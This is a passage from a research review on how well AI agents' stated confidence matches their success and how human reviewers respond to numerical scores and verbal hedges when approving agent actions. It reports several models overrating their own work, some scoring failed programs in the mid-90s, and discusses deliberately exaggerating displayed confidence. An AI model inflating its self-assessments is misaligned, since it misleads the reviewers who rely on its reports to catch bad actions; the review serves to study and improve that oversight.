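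The method needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with models whose makers don't provide them. Zhang and colleagues tested it mainly on questions with a known answer. It is unknown whether the method would give a low score to a run that deletes the wrong branches, because an agent can assign high probabilities to the tokens of a wrong command.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) predicts success from a model's internal activity. This did better than methods based on the model's output for three small models, but it requires access to the model's internals. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) instead uses records of past tasks. Its method had the best average calibration and discrimination of those it compared on all nine test sets. A company that records which agent tasks went wrong could try something similar with a closed model.

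Training can also make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding small models in text-based games when their stated confidence matched the outcome. The models learned which tasks they were likely to fail, but mostly not which attempts at the same task would fail, which is what a reviewer needs to know when deciding whether to approve a particular deletion.

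### Newer models

The agents in Kaddour's experiment succeeded on between 22% and 35% of tasks. Newer agents succeed much more often, which by itself limits how overconfident they can be on average. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time can't overstate its average chance of success by more than five percentage points, even if it can't tell which tasks it will fail.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild programs from scratch and rate their own work from 0 to 100, then compared each rating with the percentage of hidden tests the program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average. The later GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated its work, and gave scores in the mid-90s to several programs that passed fewer than half of the tests.

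Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than ten points. It gave itself 86 for programs that passed 99.5% and 96.7% of the tests. But both newer models greatly overrated their attempts to rebuild the programming language PHP. Each gave itself about 70, while the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. These self-ratings were lower than usual, but they didn't show that the work had almost completely failed, which is when a reviewer most needs a warning.

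The difference between companies' models also appears in a test on finance documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had agents answer 41 questions three times each by searching a folder that also contained irrelevant files. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 98%, and it was right 79% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 88% confidence and was right 81% of the time. Fable 5 also used more of the scale, and was right on 89% of the answers it rated 90 or above and 65% of those it rated from 80 to 89. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 118 of its 123 answers at 90 or above, so a reviewer could hardly use its scores to choose which answers to check.

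The automatic grader in that test marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the true gaps are probably somewhat smaller. Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80, but this fell to about 50% after a provisional correction of the grading.

Open-weight models are also overconfident. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to estimate their chances of success before starting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, was overconfident by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on another. Two models small enough to run on a personal computer were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. One of the small models estimated an 88% chance of success on a particular task and then failed all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 also estimated 88% and succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts, or 81%. A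 company that switches to a cheaper model therefore cannot keep its old confidence cut-off, because the same estimate can correspond to very different success rates.

Most of the newer models tested are therefore still overconfident, though the average gaps for the large ones are mostly 20 points or less, compared with 34 to 55 points after standard reviews in Kaddour's experiment. The tasks differ too much to tell how much of the change comes from better self-assessment and how much from higher success rates. GLM-5.2's result on the easier set of command-line tasks is a reason for caution about crediting self-assessment. It succeeded in about 73% of its attempts, and its Brier score of 0.21 was slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have earned by stating 73% confidence every time.

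Unlike Kaddour's assessing agents, which could not run code, the agents in *FeatureArc* (2026) tested their own work, but the results only weakly predicted whether it would pass hidden tests. The agents added features to software projects in stages, and 74% of the stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of those stages, 53% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 45% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing. When the agent's own tests passed but the previous stage had failed, the share that passed the hidden tests was only 24.5%. One of the agents, Claude Opus 5.5, spent 15% of its actions on testing, whether the previous stage had failed or not.

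*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that 59% of ten models' failures on coding requests came after the agent's own tests had passed. An agent that has misread a requirement is likely to write code and tests that share the mistake. For example, if it wrongly interprets a requirement to mean that back-to-back classes should merge, its test will check that they merge, and the passing test will look like a reason for confidence.

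## Experiments on confidence shown as a number

Agents' confidence scores are often too high and only weakly distinguish good work from bad. Even accurate scores would help only if people used them well. To find out whether they do, researchers show people an AI's answer with a confidence score and record when they follow the answer. In most of these experiments, the AI gives advice on puzzles or predictions with known answers instead of taking actions.

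### Better-calibrated trust, the same decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants made a prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half also saw accurate figures for how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

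People who saw the AI's confidence as a number followed the AI much more often when its confidence was above 80%, even if they had to delegate the decision without seeing the AI's prediction. People who saw no number followed the AI about equally often whatever its confidence. Showing the number made people's trust better calibrated, but it did not make their final decisions more accurate.

Participants working alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Cases where the AI had low confidence were also hard for people, and on average people were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. Rejecting a prediction that has a 55% chance of being right helps only someone who would do better than 55%. When the AI was very confident, people had mostly reached the same answer already, so they had little to gain by following it. Each of the eight versions of the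 experiment had only nine participants, so a small improvement could have gone undetected.

Confidence is worth more when the person and the AI fail on different cases. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out the benefit for a person who is right with probability h on every case, and who follows the AI whenever its score implies a better chance than h:

joint accuracy = h × [a·Φ(r) + (1 − a)·Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

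r = [logit(h) − logit(a)] ÷ d − d ÷ 2

Here a is the AI's accuracy, and d is the distance between its scores for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The function logit(p) is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and Φ(x) is the proportion of the standard bell curve below x. The person overrules a share Φ(r) of the AI's right answers and a share Φ(r + d) of its wrong ones.

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time but has an AUROC of only 0.64, the pair reaches 81% accuracy. With an AI that is right 70% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.92, the pair reaches 84%. The less accurate AI helps more because the person can better tell when to overrule it. Li and Steyvers also had 110 people judge which colour was most common among moving dots, and found that people decided better when the AI's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong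 ones.

The formula assumes that the person does as well on cases that are hard for the AI as on cases that are easy for it. Zhang's participants did worse on the hard ones, so knowing when to doubt the AI helped them little.

### Confidence that points the wrong way

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied misleading confidence. They asked 184 people to answer 20 logic puzzles, then showed them advice from a simulated AI and let them change their answers. The advice was right for half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26% on their own. Participants read that the system was "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident. The researchers chose words over percentages because people interpret the same percentage differently.

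In eight puzzles, the advice was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Accuracy on these rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers (95% interval 18 to 23). In seven puzzles, the advice was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, and accuracy rose by only two points (0 to 4). The other five came with medium confidence.

| AI's confidence | Accepting wrong advice (odds ratio) | Rejecting right advice (odds ratio) | Usefulness (1 to 4) |
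|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

The odds ratio compares how often people made a mistake with how often they made the good choice. If their first answer was right, the mistake was giving it up for wrong advice instead of keeping it. If their first answer was wrong, the mistake was keeping it instead of accepting right advice. A value above 1 means that the mistake was more common.

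Overconfident advice therefore led more people to abandon right answers, though most still kept them. Most of the people whom underconfident advice could have helped did not follow it. Underconfidence did more harm in this experiment because participants' first answers were usually wrong, but overconfidence may do more harm when people approve AI agents' actions.

People found highly confident advice the most useful. Their ratings depended much less on whether the confidence matched the outcome (2.21 when it did and 2.09 when it didn't). A company that adjusted its agent's confidence to please users would probably raise it.

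Fregosi and colleagues call the matching cases "well calibrated", but even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident mistakes. The 18-point difference between the two groups of puzzles is closer to a measure of the benefit of discrimination than of calibration.

In the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the label correctly signalled whether the advice was right in eight and was misleading in seven. The labels were hardly better than chance, yet they strongly affected what people did. The first three puzzles contained no wrong advice or misleading confidence, which may have encouraged participants to trust the labels. Everyone also saw the same advice with the same label on each puzzle, so differences between the puzzles could explain part of the results.

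### Telling people that the score is off

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether a warning can remedy a biased confidence score. They ran two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

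Participants in both experiments began with ten practice photographs. Those in the second also learned whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, whether each practice answer was right, and how accurate the AI had been overall. No one received feedback on the 30 photographs that followed.

| AI's average confidence | Noticed the bias | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Gain in accuracy |
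|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, no warning or feedback | no bias | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80%, no warning or feedback | 26% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60%, no warning or feedback | 29% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70%, with information | no bias | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80%, with information | 74% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |
| 60%, with information | 76% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |

Without help, only about a quarter of people noticed a bias of ten percentage points in the confidence score. They chose between "underconfident", "well calibrated" and "overconfident", so random guessing would have been right a third of the time. Most assumed that the score was accurate.

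With the extra information, about three quarters of participants identified the bias correctly. In the overconfident group, people accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, so their accuracy gain barely changed. Their trust in the AI's answers fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on the survey's scale, although the answers were as accurate as before. They could have corrected for the overconfidence by subtracting ten points from every score, but many seem to have concluded that an overconfident AI is also bad at recognising cities.

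The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that was right 70% of the time when it showed 90% confidence, a gap twice as large as the one participants faced. A warning that gave the actual size of the bias might have worked better. The second experiment introduced the warning and two kinds of feedback together, so it can't show which reduced trust.

### Learning to correct a biased score

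People can learn to correct a confidence score if they see enough results. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched coloured dots for one second, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The dot counts were identical, so the confidence was the only useful information. Participants found out after each of 50 trials whether they had judged correctly.

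The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each. In the standard pattern, the best rule was to trust the AI when its confidence was above 50%. The best cut-off was about 75% for the overconfident AI and about 25% for the underconfident one. In the reversed pattern, low confidence meant the AI was probably right. An ideal observer who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of trials correctly.

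| Pattern | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 | Still short of the ideal by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% | 11 points |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% | 10 points |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% | 9 points |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% | 28 points |

Relative to the standard pattern, people almost completely corrected for the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence in a session that typically took nine minutes. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. The reversed pattern was much harder to correct for. Late in the session, 44% of people in that group got no more than 60% right, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

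Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two numbers, baseline trust b and sensitivity to confidence w:

logit(perceived accuracy) = b + w × logit(stated confidence)

After each trial, b and w change in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. On average, people started with b at about 0.60 and w at 0.69, so they expected an answer with 90% confidence to be right 89% of the time. If that answer turns out to be wrong, the average learning rates for the overconfident group reduce b to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The person's expected accuracy then falls from 89% to 82% at 90% confidence, and from 65% to 55% at 50% confidence, so one confident error lowers trust across the whole scale. Correcting a general bias mostly means adjusting b, but learning the reversed pattern requires w to become negative. People who failed to learn it ended with w near zero, so they had stopped using the score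 without discovering that it worked backwards.

The results depended on immediate feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of feedback, although they varied whether an assistant was consistently right or wrong, not its confidence score. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%.

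### People's own confidence drifts towards the AI's

A person deciding whether to follow an AI has to weigh its confidence against their own, but the two are less independent than they seem. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted incomes in three rounds of 40 cases, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and reported 80% confidence on average. People were right about 64% of the time.

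During the second round, people's average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's. Part of this shift remained in the third round, after the AI was removed. The shift was about as large whether the AI advised people, acted as an equal partner or made the decisions while they watched. People's confidence in their final decisions, which they rated after seeing the AI's advice, was even closer to the AI's. The average gap was three percentage points, compared with eight for their first answers.

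This drift made most people's self-assessment worse. In the second round, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence widened the gap between their own confidence and their accuracy. More accurate people were slightly more confident in the first round, but this link disappeared in the later rounds. Among those who used the AI as an adviser, people with worse-calibrated self-confidence rejected more of its correct advice.

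The drift was weaker when people received feedback on every case, and with that feedback it was no longer reliably detectable in the third round. No comparison group worked without seeing the AI's confidence, so practice could account for some of the change. Practice alone would not explain why people who started out surer than the AI often became less sure, but people with extreme scores also tend to score closer to the middle when researchers measure them again.

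*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a smaller effect of the same sort. People rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was fairly certain and 5.6 when it was not.

Drift in the reviewer's confidence is a problem for human-aligned calibration, which uses that confidence as a separate source of information. Asking reviewers how sure they are before showing them the score may not fully solve this, because earlier scores may already have influenced them.

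### Does better calibration change what people do?

A developer can often improve calibration easily by rescaling the scores, but users may not respond to the difference. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 150 people who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and 175 who decided whether to approve loans. Each participant saw 20 forecasts and learned the outcome after each one.

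Calibrating the forecasts made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed them, or to how much people said they trusted the system. But the original forecasts were already fairly well calibrated, with expected calibration errors (ECE) of 0.09 for rain and 0.06 for loans. Rescaling cut both to below 0.01. The experiment therefore shows that people don't respond to small corrections, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to correcting the gaps of 20 points or more between confidence and accuracy that some agents show.

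The researchers also tried adjusting the forecasts to how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher:

perceived probability = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, the value the researchers used for Americans, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. The system would therefore have to display 90% to convey a 79% chance. When Nizri and colleagues applied an approximate version of this correction to the calibrated forecasts, people's decisions followed the forecasts more closely than with calibration alone, but their reported trust didn't change.

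The paper's main result is a correlation between forecasts and actions, which measures how closely people followed the forecasts rather than how well they decided. The correction also spreads the forecasts further apart, which can raise the correlation by itself. A group that saw similar numbers with random outcomes followed the forecasts less closely. But those participants could see that the forecasts were worthless, so their results don't cleanly test the effect of the spread.

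### Overstating confidence on purpose

If people discount good advice, exaggerating its confidence might help them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.07. The researchers used data on how people had responded to advice to find the distortion that should lead to the best final answers:

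displayed confidence = σ(α·|A| + β)

A is the original confidence on the logit scale, σ converts the result back to a probability, α stretches the scores and β raises the minimum. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 70% becomes 86% and no confidence is shown below 73%.

About 50 people did each task, and the researchers randomly assigned them the original or the exaggerated scores. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the paintings task and 1.7 on the cities task. Across both countries, the gain in accuracy was unlikely to be due to chance.

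The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate. The advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, while people alone were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more would help. In the city experiment of Li and colleagues, the AI was right 70% of the time and people 65%. The AI's overconfidence pushed people towards advice hardly better than their own judgement, and their accuracy gain shrank. So a team would need to know how its users compare with its model before expecting exaggerated confidence to help, and that comparison may differ from user to user.

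Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not currently suitable for practical use. Fregosi and colleagues object that exaggeration could worsen decisions in high-stakes or demanding work, where people may not see that the confidence is unwarranted. Li and colleagues point out that whoever sets the scores could steer people into choices that harm them. Users may also eventually notice the exaggeration and discount the advice itself, as people in the city experiment seem to have done once they knew about the bias.

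Overall accuracy is also the wrong goal for approvals. An agent attaches its confidence to an action it proposes, so exaggerating that confidence can only make the reviewer more likely to allow the action. This reduces false rejections but lowers the catch rate. With the costs from the earlier example, the company benefits only if the catch rate falls by less than about four percentage points for each point the false rejection rate falls.

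### Why the results differ

How much a confidence score helps depends heavily on what people know that the AI does not. Zhang's participants used the same kind of facts as the AI and struggled with the same cases. In the city experiment, people working alone were typically 65% accurate. Those with the well-calibrated AI gained 12 points, which would put them at about 77%, above the AI's 70%. Their knowledge of the cities evidently complemented the AI's, as it had in the earlier data on human-aligned calibration.

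People also need some idea of when they know better than the AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a small experiment in which each one-point increase in people's confidence in their own answers cut the odds that they would accept conflicting advice by about 42%. This is sensible if their confidence is justified. But they reached only 50% accuracy after seeing the answers of an AI that was right about 76% of the time, and they had been told how accurate it was, so many must have kept wrong answers.

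Feedback explains much of the contrast between the city experiment and *Learning to Trust*. People in the city experiment had at most ten practice trials with feedback, and the AI's average confidence was off by ten points. People in *Learning to Trust* had 50 trials and a score that separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. They also had no answer of their own to defend and no other information to use.

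The effect of showing confidence also depends on the task and the rest of the display. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence did not strongly predict whether people changed their answers in a question-answering task, and its effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. People may pay less attention to a percentage when they can also read an explanation.

Higher stakes might make people check more carefully or simply reject more, but none of the studies varied the stakes enough to test this. Participants in *Learning to Trust* earned one cent for each correct judgement, and a loan decision could gain or lose someone ten cents.

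### From predictions to approvals

People probably also take confidence scores at face value when they approve an agent's actions. They did so in experiments with puzzles, photographs and income predictions, and reviewers in the middle of other work have less time to question a number than these participants did. Most of the experiments also required people to answer before they saw the AI's advice, whereas a reviewer sees the agent's proposal straight away and may never form a separate opinion.

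Learning to correct a biased score is much less likely to carry over to reviewing agent actions. In *Learning to Trust*, the AI made about 25 errors in 50 trials, and participants heard about every one. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer would have to review about 25,000 requests to see 25 bad ones. They would also have to find out which of their decisions were mistakes.

The scores in that experiment separated right from wrong answers far better than real agents' scores do. Their AUROC, calculated from the experiment's design, was above 0.99. Kaddour's software agents typically had an AUROC of 0.55. If right and wrong answers were equally common and the scores followed a bell curve, a person using only scores of that quality could judge at most about 54% of cases correctly, however much they practised. At 0.85, the average for finished web searches, the limit would be about 77%.

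The percentage in a prediction task also refers to a single right answer. An agent's percentage can be ambiguous, like the 94% attached to the branch deletion. A reviewer could learn from experience that 94% usually means success and still be misled, if success in most past requests meant only that the command ran.

In one respect, confidence scores may suit approvals better than they suited income predictions, because the user and the agent are likely to make different mistakes. The user knows which branches they meant, while the agent may know more about what the command does. A score that clearly covered only the technical side could help the user decide what to check. But this depends on people recognising the limits of their own knowledge, which the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues often failed to do.

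Experiments on agents could test this directly by showing reviewers the same planted actions with confidence scores of different quality. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for user studies of how agents should express uncertainty. It also proposes testing whether figures based on an agent's measured consistency and predictability lead to better-calibrated trust than the agent's own stated confidence.

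## Experiments on confidence expressed in words

Most AI products don't show a confidence score, so people have to infer how sure a model is from its wording, the length of its explanation and the amount of detail it gives. Researchers have studied these cues mainly with models that answer factual questions, not with agents that ask for approval.

### What people believe and what the model's own confidence shows

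In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the probability that a model's answers were right. Each person judged 40 answers to multiple-choice exam questions or trivia questions. They saw each answer and an explanation, but not the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

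Of these people, 122 saw explanations in the model's usual style. The researchers measured two gaps between people's estimates and the model's internal confidence. The calibration gap is how much further people's estimates were from the model's actual accuracy than its internal confidence was. The discrimination gap is how much worse people's estimates were than the model's internal confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones.

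| Model and questions | ECE, model | ECE, people | AUROC, model | AUROC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, exam | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

On the exam questions, people's calibration error was about two to two and a half times the model's, mainly because they overestimated how often it was right. On the trivia questions, the calibration gap almost disappeared, but the discrimination gap remained. With all three models, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better.

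GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered only 55% and 50% of these questions correctly, so people would probably overestimate a more accurate model by a smaller margin.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

The researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations they showed to the other 179 people. The model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words.

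People's estimates followed the wording, but they also rose with the length of the explanation. The extra text did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version. An agent that writes a paragraph about why deleting some branches is safe may therefore seem more reliable than one that writes a sentence, even if neither has checked the branches.

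Both figures are below the 0.59 to 0.60 that people achieved with ordinary explanations, probably because the researchers paired each answer with all three levels of confidence, so "not sure" appeared as often on right answers as on wrong ones. The comparison suggests that uninformative expressions of doubt can make people's judgement worse, although different people took part in the two experiments.

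### When the wording matches the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%. People's calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, from 0.291 to 0.225 for PaLM 2 and from 0.165 to 0.111 for GPT-4o mini. Their AUROC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69.

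This was a simulation, because no participant saw consistently matched wording. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUROC was 0.649. These figures are less impressive but still better than those for ordinary explanations.

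On the exam questions, people also gave their own answers, and matched wording did not make these more accurate. People could tell that the model was probably wrong without knowing which option was right. When they changed the model's answer, the new answer was right 33% of the time and the original 39%. A reviewer can deny a command without knowing the correct one, so being better at telling when the model is right or wrong could help more in approvals than it did here.

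Telling a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its explanation. In one example, GPT-3.5 had the right answer to a physics question, but when told to express doubt about that answer, it ended its explanation by naming a different option as correct.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of hedges, words or phrases that soften a claim. The researchers gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was right.

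| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | not asked |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of hedge was not significant either, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better is fairly weak.

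A further analysis complicates the comparison. It breaks down the share of correct final answers by whether the AI was right and whether its answer had a hedge.

| Group | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | – | 33.0% | – |
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

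Impersonal hedges had the larger effect on the answers that contained them. People in the first-person group also did better on wrong answers without a hedge, perhaps because "I'm not sure" made them warier of the system as a whole. Their comments fit this explanation, since about 21% of them attributed the doubt to the system's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

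Random hedges could improve accuracy because the AI was wrong half the time and people trusted it too much, so almost anything that made them hesitate would have helped. The people without AI did best, and nearly all of them searched the web. With a system that is usually right, random hedges would mostly make people doubt correct answers.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, so users' preferences are again a poor guide to what improves their decisions.

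*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) cites Kim's experiment and a 2025 user study by Xu, Song and Lee as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy. Kim's participants were all in the United States and worked in English, but *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports overreliance in other languages too. In the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, people also responded strongly to "highly" and "slightly" confident, though these labels were barely informative.

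### How people interpret probability phrases

A hedge can also fail because the reader interprets it differently than the writer intended. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined earlier research on how people interpret 115 hedging phrases. Its averages can be applied to three versions of an agent's message about the branches.

| Agent's message | Average probability readers attach to the phrase |
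|---|---|
| "It is almost certain that these branches are merged." | 92% |
| "It is likely that these branches are merged." | 66% |
| "It is possible that these branches are merged." | 46% |

If readers are right about what the agent means, about one in 12 messages of the first kind will be wrong, as will one in three of the second and more than half of the third. But individual readers differ a lot. In one of the studies Duan and colleagues used, the middle half of answers for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. One reviewer could therefore read "possible" as a warning and another as reassurance.

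People agree much more on the order of phrases such as "likely" than on the exact probabilities they express. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to put numbers on 14 phrases in sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her flight will land around 6pm". As a group, they ranked the phrases consistently, although individual answers varied. Reviewers can therefore use hedges to decide which of two claims to check first, but hedges convey exact probabilities poorly.

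On average, the first-person phrase "I think it's" corresponds to 63%, and even "I'm not sure, but it may be" corresponds to 53%. These figures are rougher than those in the table because Duan and colleagues converted them from ratings on a seven-point scale.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* also cites research in which people took the same words to mean a higher probability when they described a common event than when they described a rare one. If this carries over to approvals, reviewers who rarely see an agent lose data may take a message that a command "might delete unmerged work" to mean a lower probability than reviewers who see it often.

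Words can, however, be attached to a particular claim, which gives them one advantage over a single percentage. A user who reads "These branches are merged, but I'm not sure you meant remote ones" knows exactly what to settle, which the 94% in the original request did not make clear.

Hedges can also change when one model passes on another's message. Belem and colleagues found that models' interpretations of a phrase depended much more than people's on whether the statement was true. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages that both called a finding "probable". It used "conclude" in the headline about human-caused climate change and "possible link" in the one about vaccines and autism. Softening a false claim may be welcome in a headline, but a reviewer who reads a model's summary of an agent's message may not see how sure the agent sounded.

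### Whether models' hedges track their accuracy

By default, many models' hedges only weakly indicate whether their answers are right. Tao and colleagues tested this on short factual questions. They used a program trained on people's ratings to convert each hedge into a confidence score. The table shows the AUROC on SimpleQA, with refusals to answer counted as zero confidence.

| Model | Hedges by default | Hedges when told to hedge if unsure | Confidence as a number |
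|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Tao and colleagues found that adding one line to the instructions made Claude Sonnet 4's hedges far more informative than its numerical confidence estimates, but barely helped GPT-5. A company therefore can't assume that an instruction that works for one model will work for another. GPT-5's hedges did improve substantially when it reasoned before answering.

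A model could use each hedge with its own consistent meaning, which users or software could learn. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured internal confidence by comparing repeated answers, then averaged it over all sentences containing a given hedge.

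These averages were fairly accurate within one set of questions but less accurate on others. For GPT-5, the typical error rose from 11 percentage points to 26. The errors were smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro (8 and 12 points), but its hedges all corresponded to similar levels of confidence, so its choice of hedge revealed little about how confident it was.

The most stable signal was whether the model hedged at all. The models seemed to rank their hedges similarly across tasks, but for most of them the similarity dropped sharply once Liu and Cohan excluded sentences without a hedge. For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The presence of a hedge is therefore more informative to a reviewer than the choice between "probably" and "perhaps". But this test compares a model's wording with the consistency of its answers, which can be consistently wrong.

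Interpreting a model's hedges as people usually mean them can mislead. When Duan and colleagues applied the average human meanings to GPT-4o's hedges on school maths problems, the AUROC was 0.41, which is worse than chance. Fitting the meanings to the model's own results raised the AUROC to about 0.6. GPT-4o is an old model, but users of newer models also have no way of knowing what their model's hedges mean.

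Models often contain information about their own accuracy that their hedges don't convey. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activity contained well-calibrated information about accuracy, but the confidence it expressed did not reflect this. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. People who rate answers during training may prefer confident, detailed explanations, so models learn to write them. A model that has already written an answer may also continue with text that supports it.

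Training can narrow this gap. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to choose hedges according to how much its repeated answers agreed. The AUROC of its default hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of questions and from 0.48 to 0.58 on another.

### When a hedge is worth adding

A hedge makes people more likely to reject an action, whether it is good or bad. It pays only if the agent hedges often enough on the bad ones:

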